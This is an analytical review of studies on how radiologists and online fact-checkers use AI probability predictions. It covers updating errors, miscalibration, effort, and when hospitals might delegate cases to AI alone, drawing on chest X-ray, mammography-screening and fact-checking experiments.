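The estimated Bayesian's deviation falls in the same ranges where the radiologists' deviation rose. This is the best evidence that the measure did not penalise them for responding correctly. In those ranges, a Bayesian would have lowered the reports on average, but the radiologists raised them. This supports the claim that they erred, but does not show how much harm the error did. Repeating the analysis with squared error would give a better idea.

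### Counting every wrong decision equally

Agarwal and colleagues also measure how often a radiologist's follow-up recommendation disagrees with the diagnostic standard, and again find harm when the AI is uncertain. This measure counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally, but the median radiologist's recommendations imply that a miss is about twice as bad.

As the background section showed, better decisions can then produce more errors. At this ratio, the problem affects any patient whose chance of the condition is between one third and one half, and an uncertain AI prediction could easily put a patient in that range. Following up such a patient is the right decision, but dismissing them is less likely to be counted as an error. Dismissing every patient would match the standard about 85% of the time, while the radiologists' recommendations matched it 73% of the time, so a simple count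 of errors would make dismissing everyone look better than the radiologists' actual work.

The radiologists differ in how they weigh a false alarm against a miss. For the middle half of them, the estimated weight on a false alarm ranges from 0.27 to 1.26 times the weight on a miss. These ratios correspond to decision thresholds of 21% and 56%, so two radiologists with identical beliefs could reasonably make different recommendations.

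The estimated ratios also depend on the reported probabilities, which are too high on average. Suppose a radiologist recommends follow-up once the probability they report reaches 33%, but only 20% of patients given that probability have the condition. The radiologist is then acting as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, although the reported probability would give a ratio of only two.

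Martin's measure of accuracy, which classifies reported probabilities as positive or negative using a 50% cutoff, also gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. A revision from 10% to 30% doesn't affect this measure, but absolute deviation would count it as harm if the patient is healthy. This may partly explain why Martin found a small average gain from AI, although the analysis also covered more findings.

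### Recalibration or new information

The Bayesian does better than the radiologists because the AI adds information and because the boosted trees behind the benchmark correct the radiologists' habit of reporting probabilities that are too high. The trees' inputs include who made each report, so they can learn, for example, that a certain radiologist's 30% usually means 15%. A hospital could make this correction without any AI predictions.

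In one robustness check, Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the radiologists' reports to match observed frequencies, which reduced the average deviation without AI from 0.226 to 0.187. This reduction of 0.039 suggests that better calibration accounts for about half of the Bayesian's gain of 0.077. The other 0.038 is roughly how much the AI's information would further reduce the deviation for a well-calibrated radiologist who used it perfectly.

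Absolute deviation is a reasonable measure for this last comparison. If a report equals the true chance *p*, its expected deviation is 2*p*(1 − *p*), twice its expected squared error. The two measures therefore rank sets of calibrated reports in the same order. On this scale, a person who knows only the base rate scores 0.251, a recalibrated radiologist 0.187, and the Bayesian with both signals 0.149. The AI's prediction reduces the deviation by a little more than half as much as the radiologist's own reading does.

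The split is approximate. The recalibrated figure covers all three designs, while the Bayesian's gain comes from designs 2 and 3. Agarwal and colleagues also describe no separate test data for the recalibration, whereas the trees were tested on patients they had not been trained on. One of the two recalibration methods sets a radiologist's reports on a finding to zero if none of their patients had it, so those reports are always correct. These choices make recalibration look better than it is, so the AI's share of the gain could be more than half.

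Guo and colleagues (2025) use a cleaner method. They train one model to predict the truth from the human's judgement alone, and another from both the human's judgement and the AI's prediction. They work out the best decision under each model and compare the payoffs. The first model already corrects any miscalibration in the human's judgement, so the difference in payoffs measures only what the AI adds.

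Guo and colleagues applied this method to a different set of chest X-rays, using radiologists' written reports and five AI models. Their ground truth was the results of two blood tests, troponin and NT-proBNP, which doctors use to detect heart damage and heart failure. Combining the reports with any one of the models gave more information than either did alone. Agarwal and colleagues could make the same comparison by refitting their trees without the AI's predictions.

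Miscalibration also makes the effect of correlation neglect harder to measure. In the earlier example of a radiologist who says 40% when the true figure is 20%, and whose AI is useless, the estimated update term of −0.98 is all recalibration. The model with only automation neglect would move this radiologist to 28%, closer to the true figure. The model with both errors uses the unconditional update term, which is zero for a useless AI, and moves the radiologist to 41%. The calculation above would attribute the difference to correlation neglect, although the AI provides no information to count twice. Some of the 0.055 attributed to correlation neglect is therefore probably due to miscalibration.

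We can be more confident about the overall loss than about its causes, because measuring the loss doesn't require knowing whether the radiologists double-counted evidence, underweighted the AI or averaged the AI's probability with their own. After recalibration, the estimated effect of AI assistance on the radiologists' deviation was zero to three decimal places, with a standard error of 0.003. The 95% confidence interval excludes an average gain of more than about 0.006, roughly a sixth of the 0.038 that the AI's information seems to be worth.

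## When to give a whole case to the AI or to the human

Unless training can change how radiologists use the AI's predictions, a hospital might do better to choose who handles each case. Agarwal and colleagues study this choice as a *delegation* problem. The AI makes a prediction for every patient, and the hospital assigns the whole case to the AI alone, a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or a radiologist who does.

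### The delegation problem

For each AI prediction, the hospital picks the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = *m* × decision loss + cost of human time

Here *m* is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis. The *decision loss* is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, so a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm as some multiple or fraction of that. Agarwal and colleagues solve the problem for values of *m* from $1 to $100,000, without claiming to know the true value, and report how the answer changes.

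The weight on a false alarm is inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations. Each radiologist's decision threshold is the odds at the estimated probability where they are equally likely to recommend follow-up or not. The median threshold for the two main findings is 0.489. The mean is higher, at 1.16, because some radiologists recommend follow-up only at very high probabilities. These numbers describe how radiologists behave, and patients might weigh false alarms against missed cases differently.

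The researchers set the cost of a human read at $10 per patient, roughly what they paid. They use the same figure with and without the AI because the AI hardly changes reading time, and they treat the AI's prediction as free. The results are very similar when they instead charge $3.60 for each minute that radiologists typically spend on cases with a given AI prediction.

The researchers estimate the decision loss from the experiment. They compare decisions with the diagnostic standard, average the loss for each patient, and fit a smooth curve that relates the loss to the AI's prediction. They do this separately for radiologists with and without the AI.

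This step does not use Grether's equation or the estimates of *b* and *d*, so the curves stay the same even if radiologists average the two probabilities instead of adding up evidence. The analysis also avoids two problems from the previous section, because it is based on decisions rather than absolute deviations and can weight a miss and a false alarm differently.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the AI gives each of 100 patients a 40% probability of airspace opacity, but only 20 of them have it. A false alarm is half as bad as a miss, so the decision threshold is a probability of one third. An AI calibrated to the true rate of 20% would classify all 100 patients as negative.

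| Who decides | Misses | False alarms | Loss per patient | Total cost if *m* = $50 | Total cost if *m* = $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | $10.00 | $200 |
| Radiologist alone | 6 | 8 | 0.10 | $15.00 | $110 |
| Radiologist with AI | 5 | 16 | 0.13 | $16.50 | $140 |

The radiologist alone has a loss of (6 + 8 × 0.5)/100 = 0.10, which is 0.10 less than the AI's. The human read is therefore worth paying for when 0.10 × *m* exceeds $10, that is, when a missed diagnosis costs more than $100. Showing the radiologist the AI's prediction is never the best option here, because it raises the loss and saves no time.

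Now suppose 100 patients have an AI prediction of 5%, and two of them have an opacity. The AI dismisses all 100, for a loss of 0.02. A radiologist working alone finds one of the two opacities but raises 10 false alarms, for a loss of 0.06. Seeing the AI's prediction cuts the false alarms to 6 and the loss to 0.04. The prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI alone still has a lower loss, even without counting the radiologist's pay.

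Agarwal and colleagues found the same ordering in their data, measured by deviation from the diagnostic standard. When the AI's prediction was below 20%, seeing it improved radiologists' reports, but the AI alone did even better. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI.

The example also depends on how much a false alarm counts relative to a miss. Radiologists on average count a false alarm as 1.16 misses. With that weight, the radiologist's advantage over the AI in the first group shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.05, and the human read is worthwhile only if a missed diagnosis costs more than about $210.

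### The best policy for a Bayesian and for actual radiologists

Seeing a free prediction never makes a Bayesian with correct beliefs do worse on average, so the hospital has no reason to hide it. The hospital only has to decide whether a human read is worth $10. The best policy is to automate the clear cases and send the rest, along with the AI's predictions, to the Bayesian.

For airspace opacity, Agarwal and colleagues find that the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, both for a Bayesian and for the actual radiologists. Arithmetic partly explains this. When a well-calibrated AI makes the best decision given its prediction, its expected loss is at most one third of the cost of a miss, and it is that high only when the probability is exactly at the decision threshold. Even a perfect reader could save no more than that, so a $10 read is not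 worth buying if a miss costs less than $30.

The two policies diverge when a miss costs more than $100. The share of cases that go to the Bayesian with the AI rises sharply, but the AI still decides 21% of cases alone when a miss costs $10,000, because the Bayesian would reach the same decision in those cases.

With the actual radiologists, humans take part in at most 51% of cases, no matter how heavily a miss is weighted. The AI decides the rest because it is more accurate on them, as in the 5% example. In most of the cases that go to a radiologist, the radiologist works without the AI.

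Varying *m* also traces out a frontier of the lowest decision loss the hospital can achieve for each amount of human time. It runs from the AI deciding every case to the point where only accuracy matters. Radiologists who read every case unaided spend 2.8 minutes per patient and have a loss of about 12.4 per 100 patients. Moving to the most accurate point on the frontier lowers that loss and saves $4.90 per patient, because no human reads 49% of the cases and each reading costs $10. A hospital that shows radiologists every prediction could make similar gains. The researchers report qualitatively similar results for cardiomediastinal abnormality.

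A loss of 12.4 is only a modest improvement on dismissing every patient, which would give a loss of roughly 16 per 100 because about 16% of the cases in design 1 had an opacity. Reading all 100 cases costs $1,000 and lowers the loss by the equivalent of about 3.6 misses, at nearly $300 per miss avoided. That would be cheap for catching a cancer but expensive for catching a haze that clears up without treatment.

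### How firm the conclusion is

The argument for letting the AI decide when it is confident is stronger than the argument for hiding its prediction when it is uncertain. Having a radiologist decide costs the same with or without the AI's prediction, so the policy chooses whichever has the lower estimated loss, however small the difference. These estimates come from only 324 patients, and Agarwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the frontier or for the share of cases in each group. The evidence that radiologists make more errors after seeing uncertain predictions supports hiding them, but some of the assignments could rest on differences so small that another sample would reverse them.

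The data also contain few AI predictions above 80%, so they provide little evidence about who should handle patients the AI rates as almost certainly ill. If the AI decided those cases alone, it would be sending patients for treatment or further tests, which is a bigger step than clearing healthy ones.

The policy covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist's $10 fee covers the whole X-ray. Suppose the AI could decide 49% of cases for each of two findings. If the cases it could decide for one finding were unrelated to those it could decide for the other, it could decide both findings for only 24% of patients. A radiologist would still read the other 76% of X-rays, and the saving would fall from $4.90 to $2.40 per patient. In practice the two sets of cases probably overlap more than this, but X-rays can show many more than two findings. Agarwal and colleagues say their approach suits situations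 where the treating doctor has a single condition in mind.

Newer AI systems may reduce this problem. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a January 2026 review, reports that AI could sort an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays without a radiologist, and 54.8% in a study of more than half a million. The share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% between studies, mainly because some used patients who were more likely to be ill. On average, the AI missed about 2% of abnormal X-rays (97.8% sensitivity). CheXpert dates from 2019, so its 49% is a poor guide to what a hospital could automate today.

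The policy also treats radiologists as interchangeable, although they differ greatly in accuracy. A hospital with unusually good radiologists should probably automate fewer cases. The policy sorts patients only by the AI's prediction, but a hospital could also use the clinical history. A detailed note from the treating doctor might be a good reason to send a case to a human even when the AI is confident.

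Training could change the best policy. The radiologists in this experiment got no feedback on how well they used the AI. If they learned to account for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, the best policy would move toward the Bayesian one, in which humans see the AI's prediction in most cases.

Sorting the cases could also change how radiologists read them. In the experiment, radiologists without the AI saw a random mix of patients. Under the new policy, they would see mostly patients the AI was unsure about, and they could infer this even if the hospital hid the prediction. They might expect more disease, work more slowly or become more cautious. Some of the same researchers return to this problem in the fact-checking study that the next section covers.

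Some evidence from breast screening suggests that sorting cases by AI prediction affects how much effort radiologists put into them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found that radiologists in Germany spent less time on mammograms the AI had tagged as normal than on others. This could be a sensible use of their time, but it means neither the $10 cost nor the accuracy of a human read is fixed.

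The formula also omits liability. A hospital might face larger claims when an AI working alone misses a disease. If this adds an expected $5 to every automated case, the radiologist in the 40% example is worth hiring once a miss costs $50, rather than $100. An extra cost of $10 or more would cancel the saving in human time, and the hospital would automate only where the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the radiologist.

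### Letting software combine the reports

The hospital could also hide the AI's prediction from the radiologist, collect the radiologist's probability, and have software combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues calculate the Bayesian's beliefs this way, so their results for the Bayesian can serve as a forecast for this arrangement, provided that radiologists report as they did in the experiment. By that forecast, combining reports would be better than either human option for most cases once a miss costs well over $100.

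A logistic regression with two inputs, the AI's prediction and the report of a radiologist who had the clinical history, improves on the AI alone. It produces the combined prediction with an AUC of 0.88 mentioned earlier. The gain over the AI alone varies a lot between the researchers' robustness checks. In design 2, the AI ranks at the 67th percentile of radiologists and the combination at the 91st, but when the researchers drop ambiguous cases, the AI ranks at the 61st and the combination at the 62nd. For airspace opacity alone, they rank at the 69th and 71st.

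Agarwal and colleagues leave this system for future work because radiologists might stop reporting honestly. Suppose the software averages the radiologist's and the AI's log-odds and recommends follow-up when the combined probability is above one third. A radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of an opacity but expects the AI to predict 10%. An honest report would give a combined probability of 25%, and the software would not recommend follow-up. By reporting 70%, the radiologist can raise the combined probability to 34%, which is enough for follow-up. If many radiologists did this, the hospital would have to refit the formula to give their reports less weight, which would encourage them to exaggerate more. Radiologists might also read less carefully if they no longer made the final decision.

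*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a less mechanical version, used in the British GEMINI study. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled disagreements. If the human readers decided not to recall a woman but the AI had flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram again with the suspicious areas marked. The first readings are independent of the AI, so nobody can count its evidence twice at that stage. Senior readers still have to weigh the AI's result in the disputed cases, and their review can only add recalls.

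*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compares several ways of combining radiologists' and AI decisions on mammograms. The best results came from taking the union of the two decisions in uncertain cases. Sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 83.9%, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, rose from 83.6% to 91.1%. The rise in specificity is puzzling because, if the union flags a patient whenever either the radiologist or the AI does, it can only add false alarms to the radiologist's own. Some of the gain must have another source, such as a difference in how the radiologists made or recorded their decisions in the two conditions.

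### Separating the roles

In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Rajpurkar, who coauthored the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue more broadly for a clear separation of roles between radiologists and AI. This is according to a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA (2025), in which Rajpurkar says the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* describes two models that divide the work within a case instead of assigning whole cases. In the doctor-first model, a radiologist records detailed findings, and the AI turns them into a short summary with diagnoses and recommendations. In the AI-first model, the AI prepares the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.

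Both models largely avoid the updating problem, because the radiologist never has to combine their own probability with the AI's probability for the same finding. But they create other risks. For example, a radiologist who relies on an AI's summary of the records may not notice what the summary leaves out. Rajpurkar and Topol think that AI must get much better at managing context before hospitals can use the AI-first model widely.

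Their proposal does not independently support the delegation result, because Rajpurkar worked on both. It is also more a future plan than a description of current systems. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar suggests that independent bodies certify the AI, and says the turning point will come when AI can handle the same range of tasks as a senior medical resident.

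One objection to giving whole cases to the AI comes from Nina Kottler, a radiologist, who told Radiology Today that patients don't want AI systems to provide their care autonomously and that hospitals should therefore improve collaboration. But Kottler also accepts that AI might play the dominant role in some tasks, such as triage, and that radiologists should lead on complex or rare conditions, which is close to the delegation policy. The remaining disagreement is about whether a human should at least glance at every case, which patients may value even if it rarely changes the diagnosis.

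*Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues for AI as a teammate instead of a doctor. It acknowledges impressive results, such as 99.9% sensitivity for a chest X-ray screening system called ChestLink, but points out that Google's medical chatbot AMIE cannot practise medicine despite outperforming primary care doctors in diagnostic conversations. This is a good argument against handing a patient's whole care to an AI, but a weaker one against the much narrower job of clearing obviously normal X-rays. The teammate view also depends on people doing better with AI than without it, which was not true on average in the radiology experiment.

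Most approved AI tools support a doctor's decision, but regulators already allow some delegation. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast-screening exams without direct review by a radiologist. The certification covers 32 countries.

### Trials that sort patients by AI score

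The best evidence on sorting patients comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI.

In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

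The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced these cancers, but it rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and the AI group required less reading.

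The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a hospital can use an AI score to decide how much human attention a case gets. It did not test giving cases to the AI alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. We also can't tell how much of the benefit came from sorting the cases and how much came from showing radiologists the AI's output.

The MASAI result is still a reason not to generalise from the chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues found little use for radiologists who see the AI's prediction, while in MASAI such radiologists did at least as well as pairs of radiologists without it. The Swedish radiologists used a different AI in their normal work, on a task with one main question, and the software marked suspicious areas as well as giving a score. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

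*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Allegretto, describes a Spanish trial that came closer to full delegation. In the trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, no radiologist read the mammograms that the AI classed as low risk, and radiologists read only about a third of all exams. The programme detected 15% more cancers and recalled nearly 15% more women, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as recalls normally do. The increase in detected cancers doesn't show how many the AI missed among the women it cleared. To find out, researchers have to follow those women for years, as the Swedish team did.

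The cutoffs in such studies rarely come from a calculation like the one above. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, lists a simulation in which the researchers chose the cutoff so that the AI would clear about half of all exams. This workload target implies some value for a missed cancer, which the delegation formula would make explicit.

A cutoff can also stop working when a hospital adopts it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and increased cancer detection by 17.7%. The study then ran the AI at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate the threshold because the AI's scores had shifted. The same would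 apply to a policy based on CheXpert's predictions for 324 patients at Stanford.

Another British trial, EDITH, is about to start recruiting. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that the AI will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

None of these trials tested the advice to hide uncertain predictions, which would require randomly varying whether radiologists saw the AI's output for patients with the same score. A hospital could run this test by withholding the output for a random half of the patients in the uncertain range. If the MASAI researchers also scored the control group's mammograms, their data might already allow a related comparison between women with a score of 10 in the two groups. Two radiologists read each of these mammograms, but only those in the intervention group had the AI.

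## Choosing what to automate and what to show without a belief model

The delegation policy for radiology assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment, but sorting the cases could change what they expect to find and how hard they look. Grether's equation doesn't cover these changes either, because it has no term for effort and takes the radiologist's own signal as given.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a way to choose a policy that allows for both kinds of change without modelling how people form beliefs. The latest version, from August 2026, tests the method on online fact-checking. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology study.

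One of its calculations shows why the mix of cases matters. Suppose the AI accepts every statement it rates above 58% likely to be true, and people judge the rest without seeing its rating. People judged 61.2% of these remaining statements correctly when they were mixed in with the others. But about two thirds of all the statements were true, and people who know that the AI has removed the likely true ones should be more suspicious of the rest. Allowing for this raises their predicted accuracy to 65.3%.

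### A curve that replaces the belief model

The method requires an AI with calibrated probabilities. *V*(*x*) is the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see an AI probability of *x*. To measure it, researchers show people the AI's probability on many cases and record how often they are right at each value. The researchers don't need unaided reports, estimates of *b* and *d*, or a model of how the two signals overlap. Economists call *V* a *sufficient statistic* because the best policy depends on people's behaviour only through *V*.

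If the AI decides a case alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If accuracy is the only goal, the AI should decide alone wherever *V*(*x*) is lower than that. A Bayesian with correct beliefs would never be less accurate than the AI, because they could always copy it, so automation improves accuracy only when people have wrong beliefs or update them incorrectly.

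The shape of *V* determines what to show people in the remaining cases. The AI could give its exact probability, or it could combine several, for example by reporting 50% for an equal mix of cases it rates at 40% and 60%. People are then right with probability *V*(50%) instead of the average of *V*(40%) and *V*(60%). If *V* is convex, meaning it curves upward like a bowl, the average is at least as high, so the AI should show the exact number. If *V* bulges upward somewhere, perhaps because people stop checking when the AI reports high confidence, combining probabilities can help.

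In an invented example, the AI rates 100 statements at each of four probabilities. The table shows how many statements the AI would get right alone and how many of them people would get right after seeing its rating.

| AI's probability | AI alone | People who see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90 | 80 |
| 40% | 60 | 63 |
| 60% | 60 | 67 |
| 90% | 90 | 86 |

Suppose also that *V*(50%) is 64%. The policies then compare as follows:

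- The AI decides everything: 300 of 400 correct, or 75%.
- People decide everything and see the AI's probability: 296, or 74%.
- People decide everything, knowing only that half the statements are true: 256, or 64%.
- The AI decides the 10% and 90% groups, and people decide the rest with its probability: 310, or 77.5%.
- The AI decides the same groups, and people decide the rest without its probability: 308, or 77%.

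Showing people the AI's probability adds 10 points when they decide every case, but only half a point when the AI decides the clear ones. The remaining predictions, 40% and 60%, are too close to 50% to be very informative.

### What the method assumes

The method assumes that *V* is the same under every policy. This requires that wording has no effect, so "likely true" must work exactly like the number it stands for. It also requires that only the average probability matters, so a message that the AI's probability is equally likely to be 50% or 90% must lead to the same accuracy as a message that it is 70%.

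The assumption holds for a Bayesian whose signal is conditionally independent of the AI's, even if they put in less effort when the AI is confident. It also holds for people who follow Grether's equation with constant weights, if the signals are independent.

It usually fails when the signals overlap. Imagine a person who knows exactly what the AI knows. If the AI rates a statement at 50%, the person can only guess and is right half the time. Now suppose the AI reports 50% for an even mix of statements that it rates at 0% and 100%. The person sees the same 50% but knows every answer, and so is always right. The method is therefore least reliable where correlation neglect is the main worry, such as when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray.

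### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky recruited American adults on Prolific, a platform for online studies, and asked them how likely statements were to be true. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims based on Wikipedia, and 65% of them were true. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and the more accurate their probabilities were, the better their chance of winning another $20. They saw the right answer after every statement.

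The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies, and it classified 73.3% of the statements correctly.

In the first round, in July 2024, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI, but not on the same statements. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following the AI. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been no better than a coin flip. A statistical test did not reject a convex *V* (p = 0.96). The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and otherwise to show people the exact probability and let them decide.

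Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) tested this policy and four others in September 2024, in the second round of *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. They had registered the choice of policies in August. Each of 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under every policy, in random order. The table compares the results with the predictions from the first round. Automated statements count as taking no human time.

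| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Human time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides when confident, people see its probability otherwise | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people work unaided otherwise | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything with a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything with the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
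| People decide everything unaided | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The three-level signal replaced the AI's probability with 24%, 57% or 81%, the average for its low, middle or high range.

The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so involving people helped. When people decided every case, seeing the AI's exact probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Hiding the probability also reduced human time by a fifth, because the best policy that hides it automates slightly more cases.

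The gain was small because the AI's uncertain predictions contained little that anyone could use, not because people made errors in using them. The researchers trained a statistical model to combine the AI's probability with participants' reports as well as possible, and it reached only 75.3%. On uncertain cases, the model did no better than the participants.

### How well the curve predicted new policies

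All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The test was less demanding for the two policies with automation, because the researchers calculated accuracy on the automated statements from the AI's calibrated probabilities. People decided fewer than half of the statements under these policies, so an error in predicting their behaviour would have affected overall accuracy less than half as much as it would without automation.

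The three-level signal is a better test because participants in the first round had never seen it. Predicted accuracy was 73% for the low level and 79% for the high level, and participants achieved 73% and 78%. A method that treats people's unaided accuracy as fixed would have predicted 61% and 74%.

The predictions failed most clearly for people working unaided, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. A likely reason is that statements that are easy for the AI are also easier for people. The prediction came from statements that were hard for the AI, which it rated at about 65%, while the unaided group judged both easy and hard statements. This slightly violates the method's assumption.

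People who saw the exact probability also did 1.2 points worse in the second round than in the first. This doesn't violate the assumption, because the policy was the same in both rounds, but it suggests that *V* can shift with details such as session length. An organisation relying on the method would need to remeasure *V* from time to time.

The researchers also used *V* to estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting new participants. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, judged 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. With this model, the best policy would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and people's contribution would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4.

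This forecast relies on *V* staying the same when the AI changes. That is doubtful because participants got much of their information from web searches, and an AI that also searches the web will share more of their evidence. Some of the AI's apparent errors were errors in the database. The researchers checked 20 statements on which the AI disagreed with the official answer and judged 12 of the official answers wrong or ambiguous.

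### Overconfidence or distrust

People who do worse than the AI they can see must be giving it too little influence. They might overrate their own evidence or underrate the AI's, and *V* looks the same in both cases. Participants' probabilities point to overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called certainly false were true.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did need a belief model to separate the two errors, overconfidence and neglect of the AI. They call people overconfident if their log-odds respond more strongly to their own signal than a Bayesian's would, and say they neglect the AI if their log-odds respond too weakly to the AI's signal.

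No participant judged the same statement with and without the AI, so the researchers matched people by rank. Suppose the AI rates some statements at 40%. Among people who can't see this rating, the 80th-percentile report corresponds to a calibrated probability of 70%. Among people who can see it, the 80th-percentile report is 55%. The researchers infer that someone whose own signal is worth 70% reports 55% after seeing the AI's 40%. A Bayesian with independent signals would report about 45%, given that 65% of statements are true. Repeating this across ranks and ratings shows how steeply reports respond to people's own signals and to the AI's.

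The matching works only if everyone follows the same updating rule and a higher signal of one's own always leads to a higher report. It also uses the time participants took and whether they looked things up to adjust for effort, so it would miss changes in effort that these measures don't capture. The researchers did not preregister this part.

They estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, correcting neglect of the AI by only 0.1, and full Bayesian updating by 2.2. In Grether's equation, the fact-checkers' weights are 0.8 on the AI (*b*) and 1.6 on their own signal (*d*), and the radiologists' are 0.26 and 0.88. Both groups show automation neglect as defined earlier, since *b* is below *d*. The main reason is a high *d* for the fact-checkers and a low *b* for the radiologists.

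This result assumes that participants reported their true beliefs on the slider. Suppose they instead exaggerated, multiplying their true log-odds by 1.6. Their true beliefs would then put a weight of 0.5 on the AI and 1 on their own signal, meaning that they distrust the AI but are not overconfident. Their true-or-false answers would be the same either way, because multiplying log-odds by 1.6 never moves a probability across 50%. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities, which is a reason to believe the reports, but people may not respond to such a rule perfectly.

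The comparison with radiologists is also uneven because the fact-checkers' own signals are calibrated, while the radiologists' main estimates use their raw unaided reports, which already contain any exaggeration. The radiologists' recalibrated weights of 0.60 and 0.64 still show no sign of overconfidence, but they make the difference in how the two groups treat the AI much smaller.

### When the AI is confident, people work less

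Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a 100% probability that it was true than when the AI gave 50%. Averaged over all statements, seeing the AI's probability had a modest effect. It cut the time per statement from 48 seconds to 45, and the share of statements for which participants used outside sources from 69% to 63%.

The lost effort made participants' own signals only slightly less accurate overall. Across all statements, those signals pointed to the right answer 0.1 percentage points less often than they would have without the AI. When the AI's probability was below 25%, the drop was 2.7 points (standard error 1.3).

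Effort may matter more in other jobs. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report that the more precise AI reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and that overall accuracy was higher with the less precise one. In such jobs, *V* would not be convex, and an employer could gain by making the AI's output less precise.

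*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) proves that for any yes-or-no question, AI advice never lowers the average quality of a rational person's decisions, even if they investigate less. The proof holds for a broad class of assumptions about the effort needed to gather information. In Dell'Acqua's model, better AI can reduce the combined performance of the person and the AI, so the conclusion depends on how one models effort. An employer may also care more about accuracy than a worker who has to do the checking.

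### Why the radiologists' best policy was different

The best policy mostly hid uncertain predictions from radiologists but showed them to fact-checkers. The two policies are still fairly similar in practice. In both studies, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide most of the rest, and neither study found much benefit from showing people uncertain predictions. However, these predictions seemed to harm radiologists' decisions, while they did not harm fact-checkers'.

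Overlap between the AI's evidence and people's is a plausible reason. The correlation between the AI's probabilities and people's unaided ones was 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. People searched the web while GPT-4o relied on its training, so they had little evidence to count twice. Radiologists and CheXpert, by contrast, looked at the same image, and in the model by Amin and colleagues, high overlap allows a weak AI to do harm.

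The predictions also differed in calibration. Fact-checkers saw calibrated probabilities, and a comprehension test checked that they understood this, whereas CheXpert's predictions were too high. Fact-checkers also learned the right answer after every statement, while the radiologists got no feedback. No experiment has separated these explanations from each other or from expertise. A good first experiment would give radiologists recalibrated predictions and give a random half of the radiologists feedback.

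Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. It would be unwise to apply the fact-checkers' weights, or the cutoffs of 33% and 69%, to any group of experts.

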